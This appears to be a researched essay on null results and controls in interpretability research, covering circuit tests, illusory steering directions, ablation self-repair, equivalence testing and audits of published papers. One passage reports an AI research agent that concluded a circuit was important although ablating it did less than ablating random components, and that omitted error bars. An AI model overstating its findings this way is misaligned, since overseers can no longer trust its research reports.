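In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits that other researchers had described. They treated each circuit as a set of connections between the model's components, and ran it alone by replacing what every other connection carried with values from a slightly altered prompt. For example, one task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the sentence intact but makes almost any two-digit ending correct.

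They set three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on each example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

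| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (who received the drink) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

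The compiled programs serve as positive controls, since their true circuits are known. The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the others come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit reproduced the model.

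Equivalence and independence are predicted nulls, because a circuit passes unless the test detects a difference. A test with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often theirs misses a real difference, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

They also used easier tests that compare each circuit with 100 random ones, built by following random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits did better than random ones containing 30%. So all four are far from arbitrary, though none is an exact account of the model.

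Removing a circuit gave less clear results. In all four cases, it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, it also did more damage than removing every connection in the model, which makes little sense if damage measures how much of the mechanism is gone. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues filled the cut connections with zeros instead of values from an altered prompt. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

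Random paths are an easy null to beat because researchers selected the published circuits partly for how well they reproduce the model. A stricter null would be the best circuit that the same discovery procedure finds in a model with random weights, or on a task with scrambled answers.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers also search for single directions that carry a variable, using the kind of swap that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. Replacing prompt B's value along a direction v of length 1 with prompt A's turns B's activation h_B into

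h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output for B can change as though the variable had A's value even when v does not carry the variable. This can happen when v combines two other directions. The first is "disconnected", which means its value differs between the prompts but does not affect anything later in the network. The second is "dormant", which means it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

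Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose input B is 1 and input A is 3, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) for B and (3, 0, 3) for A. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

1. The values along v are 1/√2 for B and 3/√2 for A, a difference of √2. All of this difference comes from h₁.
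2. Adding √2 times v to B's hidden numbers gives (2, 1, 1). The difference in h₁ has spilled over into h₂, which was zero for both inputs.
3. The output is 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, which is exactly A's output.

The intervention works perfectly without changing h₃. Swapping either h₁ or h₂ alone would have done nothing, because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and the original and replacement values of h₂ are both zero.

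Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Earlier work had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which position the repeated name occupies, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. Layer 8's MLP, which processes each token separately, lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched algorithmically for the direction in the MLP that best flipped the signal. They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

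The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

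If the MLP direction carried the signal, swapping the whole activation should have worked too, and removing the disconnected part should have made little difference. Both predictions failed for the MLP direction but held for the residual stream direction, so the search can also find a genuine direction. The disconnected part can be computed exactly for the MLP, because its 3,072 hidden activations pass through a matrix that maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. For the residual stream, it is approximated from what three of the later heads read.

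Makelov and colleagues exposed the problem by repeating the search in a null network. They replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect than the original. Testing on new data had not exposed the problem, since the figures above all come from sentences with names, objects and templates that were not used in the search.

Makelov and colleagues accept that, in principle, the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the direction could reveal one of them. But their argument implies that such a direction exists in almost every MLP between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all of these MLPs hold cancelling signals. They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why an earlier method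 for editing facts worked even in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### Maps that fit any network

The search in GPT-2 was for a single direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a much less restricted search, using a method that checks whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A reversible map φ turns an activation into a new list of numbers, and one block of the list is supposed to hold a variable from the algorithm. The experimenter replaces that block with the same block from another input, reverses the map and lets the network finish. The score is how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

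Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps, but the underlying theory doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, given four further conditions:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
- some activation at each layer can produce any given output
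- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps

Roughly, the activation identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that makes the network output it. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or whether it would work on new inputs.

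The experiments suggest that learning such a map is often feasible. On a simple yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most flexible map scored above 80% on a small untrained network. On the indirect-object task, non-linear maps reached 100% on held-out test examples with untrained Pythia models. They also fitted, less accurately, the two smallest models after training, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. But for one of the algorithms on the equality task, even a non-linear map stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

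In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. An eight-layer non-linear map, by contrast, was nearly perfect at every stage, even when the model was untrained. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect only as the model's training progressed.

A fair null must therefore use the same kind of map, the same data and the same amount of fitting for the random network as for the trained one. A trained network can score higher than a random one with a linear map, but with the eight-layer map the random network already scores perfectly, so no result from the trained network could support the claim. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which they say was never resolved. Restricting the map to linear functions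 removes the problem but could miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

### Heads whose role does not transfer

Another option is a test with no fitted parameters. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran such a test on attention heads in three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers often say that a head has a role because ablating it harms a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the harm. Quirke tested whether copying the head's activation into another prompt also transfers the computation.

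The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, ablating the five heads selected for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest fall on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Probes on the selected heads could also identify what kind of task the model was doing.

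Quirke then copied that head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head had carried over something general about the source prompt, with no sign that it had carried over addition specifically.

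Eight representative heads and groups of heads passed the three usual tests, but none passed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect when copied, some moved the answer the wrong way, and others did no better than their controls. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and didn't test whether MLPs or larger groups of components carry the operation.

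The failures are evidence against the claim that the head holds a reusable instruction such as "add". They don't show that the heads are unimportant, because ablating them did fairly specific damage. They also don't prove that no such instruction exists. As a positive control, Quirke took a vector known to carry a task and added it to Qwen's activations. The success rate rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests also had to override an explicit request, so a head could contain the instruction and still fail them.

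Quirke's override did succeed in one case, a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact state for the requested operation, and shifting that state changed the model's answer to the one the other operation would give 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. But that state was in the residual stream of a toy model, so this success doesn't establish that the test could have detected an instruction held by a head in Qwen.

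## When a null result can be trusted

Quirke's transfer tests might have missed an instruction that was there, and the same doubt applies to every predicted null. A test that can't detect an effect gives a null result whether or not the claim is true, so the result isn't evidence for the claim.

### Scores with no room to move

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on two tasks. In the copying task, the model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang used the other task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, to check whether heads that matter for copying also matter for an unrelated task.

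GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums. An accuracy of zero can't fall, which statisticians call a floor effect. If a researcher had predicted that removing the copying heads would not harm arithmetic, removing any other head would have given the same result. Accuracy near 100% can fall, but it may not reflect smaller effects, because a model can give the right word a much lower probability and still rank it first.

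Huang therefore scored the log-probability of the right answer, which can always go lower. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 copying examples, picked the five that mattered most, and tested those on 100 new examples. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which divides the probability of the right answer by about 1.5. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of these 2,000 sets had an average as high as 0.412.

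The same five heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sums by about 0.27, which accuracy would not have shown. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but random sets of heads showed a difference of that size too often to rule out chance (p = 0.078). Huang had committed to reporting a rerun with 500 examples per task whatever it showed, and in that rerun the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). So the heads matter for copying in GPT-2, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads did pass this test (p = 0.001).

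A coarse measure, like a floor, can hide a real effect. Besides measuring probabilities, Eftekharizadeh checked whether removing the expert's cue from the activations changed the text of a model's explanation. In one run on Llama-3.2-3B, the measured change was exactly zero in 1,987 of 2,010 cases. The model always wrote its most probable word, so a small shift in probability rarely altered the text. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0, but he attributes this to the measure's resolution and does not count it as evidence of no effect.

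### Models that make up for the damage

Ablation can also have little effect because the rest of the model compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the score lost to ablations in the middle layers. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

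A small ablation effect can be misleading, as in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where three heads help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for that name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

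Ablating a backup head can have no effect while the main heads are working, so correctly predicting a null result doesn't show that the head is irrelevant. Gong and colleagues looked for heads whose ablation did more damage after the three main heads were removed. This method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the backups were not simply responding to any disturbance.

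In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that many of these components were already working against the main one, so removing it also removes their opposition, which cancels part of the loss. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, so they varied the main component's signal in steps, from its normal value through zero to the value for the opposite answer. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while one that was already opposing the main component should change in proportion to the signal.

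Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). This favours the proportional account for these components, but they were selected because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the share that worked against the signal may not be typical.

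Under either account, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Gentler interventions have the same problem. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found compensation in a Pythia model when the weights of certain heads were stored at very low precision, which damages the heads but leaves them running.

### Faulty instruments

Sometimes an intervention changes something other than what the researcher intended. A transformer layer computes each head's output separately, places the outputs side by side, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate one head, the researcher has to zero its output before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed a block of the same size after the mixing, which removes a little of every head. A null result from that code wouldn't show whether the named head matters. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured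 by the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions disagreed on all five of the most important heads.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six mistakes from a research programme on how models decide to refuse requests. Several involve a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions that represent moral content. A score measures how much of another direction, such as the one for refusal, lies inside this subspace. It is the length of the part inside as a fraction of the direction's full length.

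| Apparent result | What was wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| In OLMo-3, a direction that scores low just before the model answers lies outside the moral subspace | Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap with the subspace | Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the top 5% of random ones (0.557 and up) |
| One extreme dimension distorts measurements at the token where Llama decides | The dimension is extreme at other tokens | Its share of the variance came from those other tokens. Rescaling barely changed the null at the deciding token |
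| In Qwen and Llama, directions overlap with the moral subspace no more than random ones do | A few huge dimensions dominated the random directions | The null's own score was close to its maximum |
| MLP layers supply 23% of OLMo-3's refusal signal | The calculation left out a normalisation step. The corrected share is 38% | The parts added up to 3.05 times the whole |
| Reasoning can push GPT-OSS towards refusing but not away from it | The model already refused the requests used to test the second half | The success rate was 0 of 7, and the interval had zero width |
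| Harmful content pushes Llama towards refusal more than removing it pushes Llama back | The measurement came from layer 16, after Llama had decided | Removing harmful content had a clear effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at 16 |

The GPT-OSS result was another floor or ceiling effect. When given stronger arguments that the request was harmless, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

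The saturated null in the third row came from an attempt to make the comparison fair. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a vector drawn evenly from the whole space is a weak baseline. Reblitz-Richardson instead drew random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favours the parts of the space that the model uses most.

In Qwen, a single dimension held 59% of the variance. If the remaining 41% is spread thinly over thousands of other dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine of about √0.59, or 0.77, with the dominant one. Nearly all the random directions then lie along roughly the same line, and any subspace that overlaps with that line will overlap with most of them. The 95th percentile of the random scores was 0.92 out of 1, so a real direction would stand out only if it lay almost entirely inside the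 moral subspace. The problem didn't arise in OLMo-3, where the largest dimension held 1.4% of the variance.

One remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation. Its success can be measured by the effective number of dimensions,

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one of the principal axes. D is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and equals the full number of dimensions if the variance is the same along all of them. Rescaling raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Another remedy is to delete every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. On one test of the refusal direction, the two remedies gave opposite answers. After rescaling, refusal scored 0.20 and its controls 0.10, but after deletion it scored 0.21 and they scored 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no repair to the null can settle such a case, and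 that the researcher should measure at a different token or with a different prompt format.

These examples come from one research programme, and each mistake appeared in only one or two of its four models. The list also includes only mistakes that somebody caught.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Even a sound test can miss an effect if there is too little data. An ordinary significance test rejects the assumption of no effect only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) points out that this favors researchers who want to show there is no effect, because the less data they collect, the more likely they are to get that result.

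Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the true effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, whereas a standard test assumes there is no effect. The researcher sets the margin in advance as the largest effect that would count as negligible, then rejects the assumption if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

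Suppose a researcher tests the earlier prediction that a sentiment vector will change accuracy on 500 arithmetic questions by less than 2 percentage points. Steering turns 31 right answers wrong and 26 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 5 questions, or 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. This fall is far from statistically significant, and many researchers would report that the vector doesn't affect arithmetic. But the 90% interval is −1 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or about −3.5 to +1.5. This extends past the 2-point margin, so the result is inconclusive. If the fall stayed at 1 point, the researcher would need around 3,100 questions to show that it was within the margin.

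Fitzgerald re-analysed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from the top five economics journals. Between 37% and 63% of the estimates failed an equivalence test, even with generous margins of 0.2 standard deviations in one version and a partial correlation of 0.1 in another. Surveyed researchers thought a failure rate of about 11% to 13% would be acceptable. A failure means that the data can't rule out an effect larger than the margin, not that an effect exists.

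In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues found the same problem in cancer biology. A large replication project had counted 11 of 15 null results as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the new one found a significant effect. Only 4 of the 15 passed an equivalence test in both studies.

Machine-learning experiments often have too few training runs to support a null result. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, revisited a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 had only about a 3% chance of passing. Each method would need about 12 runs for an 80% chance, even if the two truly performed the same.

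Repeating an experiment doesn't make a null result more trustworthy if every run has the same flaw. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token, beyond what the model's own confidence revealed. In a small Qwen model, probes with fewer than 450 training tokens per dimension detected almost no signal, and refitting them from different random starts gave nearly the same result each time. With more than 600 tokens per dimension, the signal appeared. The earlier refits had agreed because they all had too little data.

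### What to report with a null result

Readers can judge a null result if the report includes a positive control, an interval for the effect, the largest effect that would count as negligible, and the number of control draws. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports most of these. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials on two of the models, the answers distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of about 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

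As a positive control, Ferrara finetuned one of the models to report such changes, and it then answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. The procedure can therefore detect a strong signal. A control is more informative if its effect is about as hard to detect as the one in question, so Luo and colleagues' vector for French is little evidence that their test could detect a weaker vector. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a null result in which all the positive controls worked, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

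The control also has to work at the layer being tested. The positive control for SAE labels in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* often failed in the larger Pythia model. In one layer of that model, the test detected only 7% of the control ablations, and 93% of them did less damage to the labelled token than to other text.

Ferrara's data put the models' advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC (p < 0.0001), or below 0.11 points at the 5% level. Ferrara derived these margins from the data instead of fixing one beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar bounds and explains that they rule out larger effects but don't show that the remaining ones are negligible. Showing that requires a separate argument about how large an effect must be to matter. Ferrara's argument is that no monitoring system could use a signal this weak.

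The interval covers only sampling error, not the effect of how unreadable answers are handled. Ferrara had dropped every pair with an unreadable answer. Counting those answers as no report of a change moved the estimate from 0.004 to −0.122 on a different scale, where 0 is chance. The null result also applies only to the yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer in every usable trial, so its answers could not distinguish altered from unaltered trials, but its stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.647.

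The number of random draws limits what a control can show. Ferrara trained probes to detect the changes from the activations, and compared each one with 200 probes trained on shuffled labels. None of the 200 did as well as the real probe, which gives a Monte Carlo p-value of 1/201, the lowest possible with 200 draws. If 20 random steering vectors all have no effect, up to 14% of such vectors could still have one, at 95% confidence. With 300 vectors, the limit is about 1%.

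## How often published work includes such tests

Three audits from 2026 are relevant to how often interpretability papers include predicted nulls, but none counted them directly. One examined whether papers test the assumptions behind their causal claims, another whether they claim more than their methods support, and the third whether they report statistical uncertainty. A paper could include many random control vectors and still do badly on the first two.

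### Ten papers and their assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) graded ten papers about circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations). They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before an experiment supports a causal conclusion. For example, if a behaviour disappears when researchers ablate a circuit, they can conclude that the circuit normally produces the behaviour only by assuming that the ablation didn't disturb some other pathway. Economists usually state such assumptions, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

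| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None did both. Two made an explicit causal claim without a basis, and eight only implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section on them. Six discussed them partly and four not at all |
| Does the paper include a falsifiability test? | None did. Three had a sensitivity analysis and seven had neither |
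| Does the paper treat a good validation score as causal evidence, without stating the assumptions this requires? | Five did, three partly did and two did not |

The question about falsifiability comes closest to counting predicted nulls, but it can miss them. Makelov and colleagues repeated their search on an MLP with random weights, yet their paper is one of three that received only partial credit. A score of zero out of ten therefore doesn't mean that none of the ten papers tested a predicted null.

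Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so they don't present the results as estimates for the whole field. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding no falsifiability tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers independently. Neither coder recorded a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the papers, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, publication details and type of method. Such a section would normally be in the body of the paper, so the coders would probably have recorded none even if many papers had one.

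The coders agreed about falsifiability for 77% of the papers. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned their own labels to the papers at random. Kappa was 0.52, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about half the papers by chance. For the question about stating assumptions, kappa was only 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation score as causal evidence, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

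### The wording of 186 claims

A different paper with the same short title, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), compares what researchers wrote with what their methods can show. It places each of 186 claims from 50 papers on the causal ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. Association: two things occur together. A probe gives evidence of this kind.
2. Intervention: changing one thing changes another on average. Steering and ablation give evidence of this kind.
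3. Counterfactual: a particular output would have been different if something inside the model had been different. The coding scheme also puts claims that a component is necessary, or is the only mechanism, on this level.

Each claim received one level for its method and one for its wording, and the gap between them was

gap = max(0, level of wording − level of method)

If a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" sentiment, the method is on level 1 of the scheme and the wording is on level 3, a gap of two. The gap is one if the researcher writes that a steering vector "controls" sentiment.

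Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. For 12 claims, the gap depended entirely on a conventional verb or on the word "the", as in "the circuit". Counting those claims as having no gap lowers the share with a gap to 47.0%.

The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The coding scheme treats "encodes" as a level 3 claim, but a checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a level 1 claim. Under the checklist, the researcher with the sentiment probe has not overclaimed. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many people use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can read something. They ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

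Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the levels, with some human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then independently classified all 186 claims using the same instructions. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, which missed the threshold.

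The share of claims labeled as having a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the annotator to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 labeled 41.9% of claims as having a gap on its second pass, with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% originally. The choice of annotator therefore matters more than the sampling error in the confidence interval. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

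Adding null tests would hardly change this measure. A steering experiment is on level 2 with or without random controls, so the gap rate would stay the same if every steering paper in the sample added a thousand random vectors as controls and kept its wording.

### Missing error bars

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that reads an interpretability project, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. The team tried it on 30 projects. An AI research agent produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from published research by humans.

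One checklist item requires key results to come with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and an explanation of what these measure. All 20 projects by the AI agent and 4 of the 10 by people failed this item, or 80% overall. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects one research agent. Even if the 10 human projects had been a random sample, their results would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

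The coding seems fairly reliable. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project, and the overall failure rate was 80% whether the threshold was one failure in three runs or two. Its agreement with human reviewers on this group of checklist items was mostly between 90% and 100%. But each project had only one reviewer, and all three reviewers were among the paper's authors.

An error bar isn't a null test either, because a researcher can report a precise confidence interval for a steering vector's effect without ever trying a random vector. Counting controls wouldn't be enough, as one of the projects shows. The AI agent had searched for a circuit that a model uses to deal with unanswerable questions. Ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the agent still concluded that the circuit was important. A survey that recorded only whether a project included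 a random control would have counted this one as a success.

### Controls in individual papers

An early steering paper by Turner and colleagues shows what a direct count of such tests would have to look for. Turner and colleagues described their random-vector control in an appendix. They drew the vectors from a normal distribution and scaled them to the length of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, but didn't state how many they drew. At strength 1, random vectors had little visible effect on the writing. At strength 10, which they had used to make the writing angry, a random vector changed the writing noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, random vectors changed the model's predictions more than the anger vector did. A vector made from gibberish text disrupted the writing even at a length comparable to strength 1, so the two kinds of control were not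 interchangeable.

The researchers fixed the text generation settings before the experiments began, but not the vectors. They acknowledge trying different pairs of prompts until they found ones that worked. They also left out one of their twelve best demonstrations because its first three outputs were unimpressive. Elsewhere in the paper, they list several vectors that failed.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, a method that many later studies use. The main text reports no random-vector or shuffled-label control, but its other checks include subtracting each vector as well as adding it. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, adding and subtracting the vector moved the multiple-choice score in opposite directions for six of the seven behaviours. The exception was sycophancy, where the score was 0.63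 without steering, 0.56 after subtracting the vector and 0.60 after adding it. With 50 questions, the small drop after adding the vector could easily be noise, but it is not evidence that the vector increased sycophancy.

Another check was close to a predicted null. Panickssery and colleagues measured whether steering affected general knowledge, using 570 questions from the MMLU benchmark, rewritten to have two options each. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering had no significant effect, with some variation. But guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The model may have become less confident without getting more answers wrong. The main text gives no confidence interval and no preset limit on how large a fall would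 count as negligible.

They also used the same 50 questions to choose the best layer for steering and to measure the effect they reported. For a fair random control, they would need to try each random vector at every layer and score it at its best one.

Later studies that include random or shuffled controls vary widely in how many they draw. The table gives the smallest p-value possible with each number of draws, before correction for multiple tests.

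| Study | Control | Draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Random vectors of equal length | Not stated | Unknown |
| Panickssery and colleagues | None in the main text | None | None |
| Jung and colleagues | Random vector of equal length | 1 | 0.5 |
| Radwan | Random directions | 3 | 0.25 |
| Raj | Random and shuffled-label vectors | 20 of each kind | 0.048 |
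| Ferrara | Probes trained on shuffled labels | 200 | 0.005 |
| Luo and colleagues | Random and shuffled-label vectors | 320 of each kind | 0.003 |
| Huang | Random sets of attention heads | 1,000 of each kind | 0.001 |

Luo and colleagues also preregistered the rule for passing their test, as did Eftekharizadeh in the study of biased answers. These examples can't show how common controls are, or whether practice has improved since 2023, because several of the later studies set out to examine controls.

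These papers suggest that a proper count would require coders to read full texts, because someone who read only abstracts would miss the random vectors in Turner and colleagues' appendix. Coders would also need to record the type of control, the number of draws, what the control showed, and whether the researchers had committed to a prediction. A simple yes or no would treat one random vector the same as a thousand. A random sample of about 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share with a given control to within 10 percentage points. The count would still miss controls that researchers ran but didn't report, which Dreber and colleagues' work on placebo tests suggests could be a real problem.

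Such a count would probably be easier to do reliably than the existing audits, because checking whether a paper reports 20 random vectors takes much less interpretation than assigning a level to a word like "encodes." Joshi and colleagues estimate that all their repeat coding by language models cost about $139.

### Proposals to raise the rate

Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, looked at 191 position papers (papers that argue for a view) submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. Only one included an explicit statement of what would undermine its position. The papers covered machine learning in general, so the result doesn't show how often interpretability papers include such statements. An argument about research policy is also harder to refute with an experiment than a claim about a steering vector is.

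Yang and colleagues suggest that every position paper should end its introduction with a sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine its central claim. If the sentence were missing or empty, reviewers would ask for a revision but wouldn't reject the paper outright. Yang and colleagues expect that writing it would take serious authors almost no effort.

Interpretability journals and conferences could easily adopt the same rule, but an author could satisfy it with something as vague as "ablation fails". The language model coded all 191 papers as containing a claim from which a reader could infer a test, which suggests that a lenient reviewer would accept almost anything. Authors would also write the sentence at submission, after seeing their results, so readers would learn what the authors now accept as a refutation, but not whether they had committed to it before running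 the experiments. Requiring a measure, a threshold and the date of the prediction would make the sentence more useful but harder to write.

Lin and Liu go further, asking authors to number their assumptions and, for each important one, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it. They recognise that this could produce boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. A researcher could still comply without testing any predicted null result, because a statement is enough.

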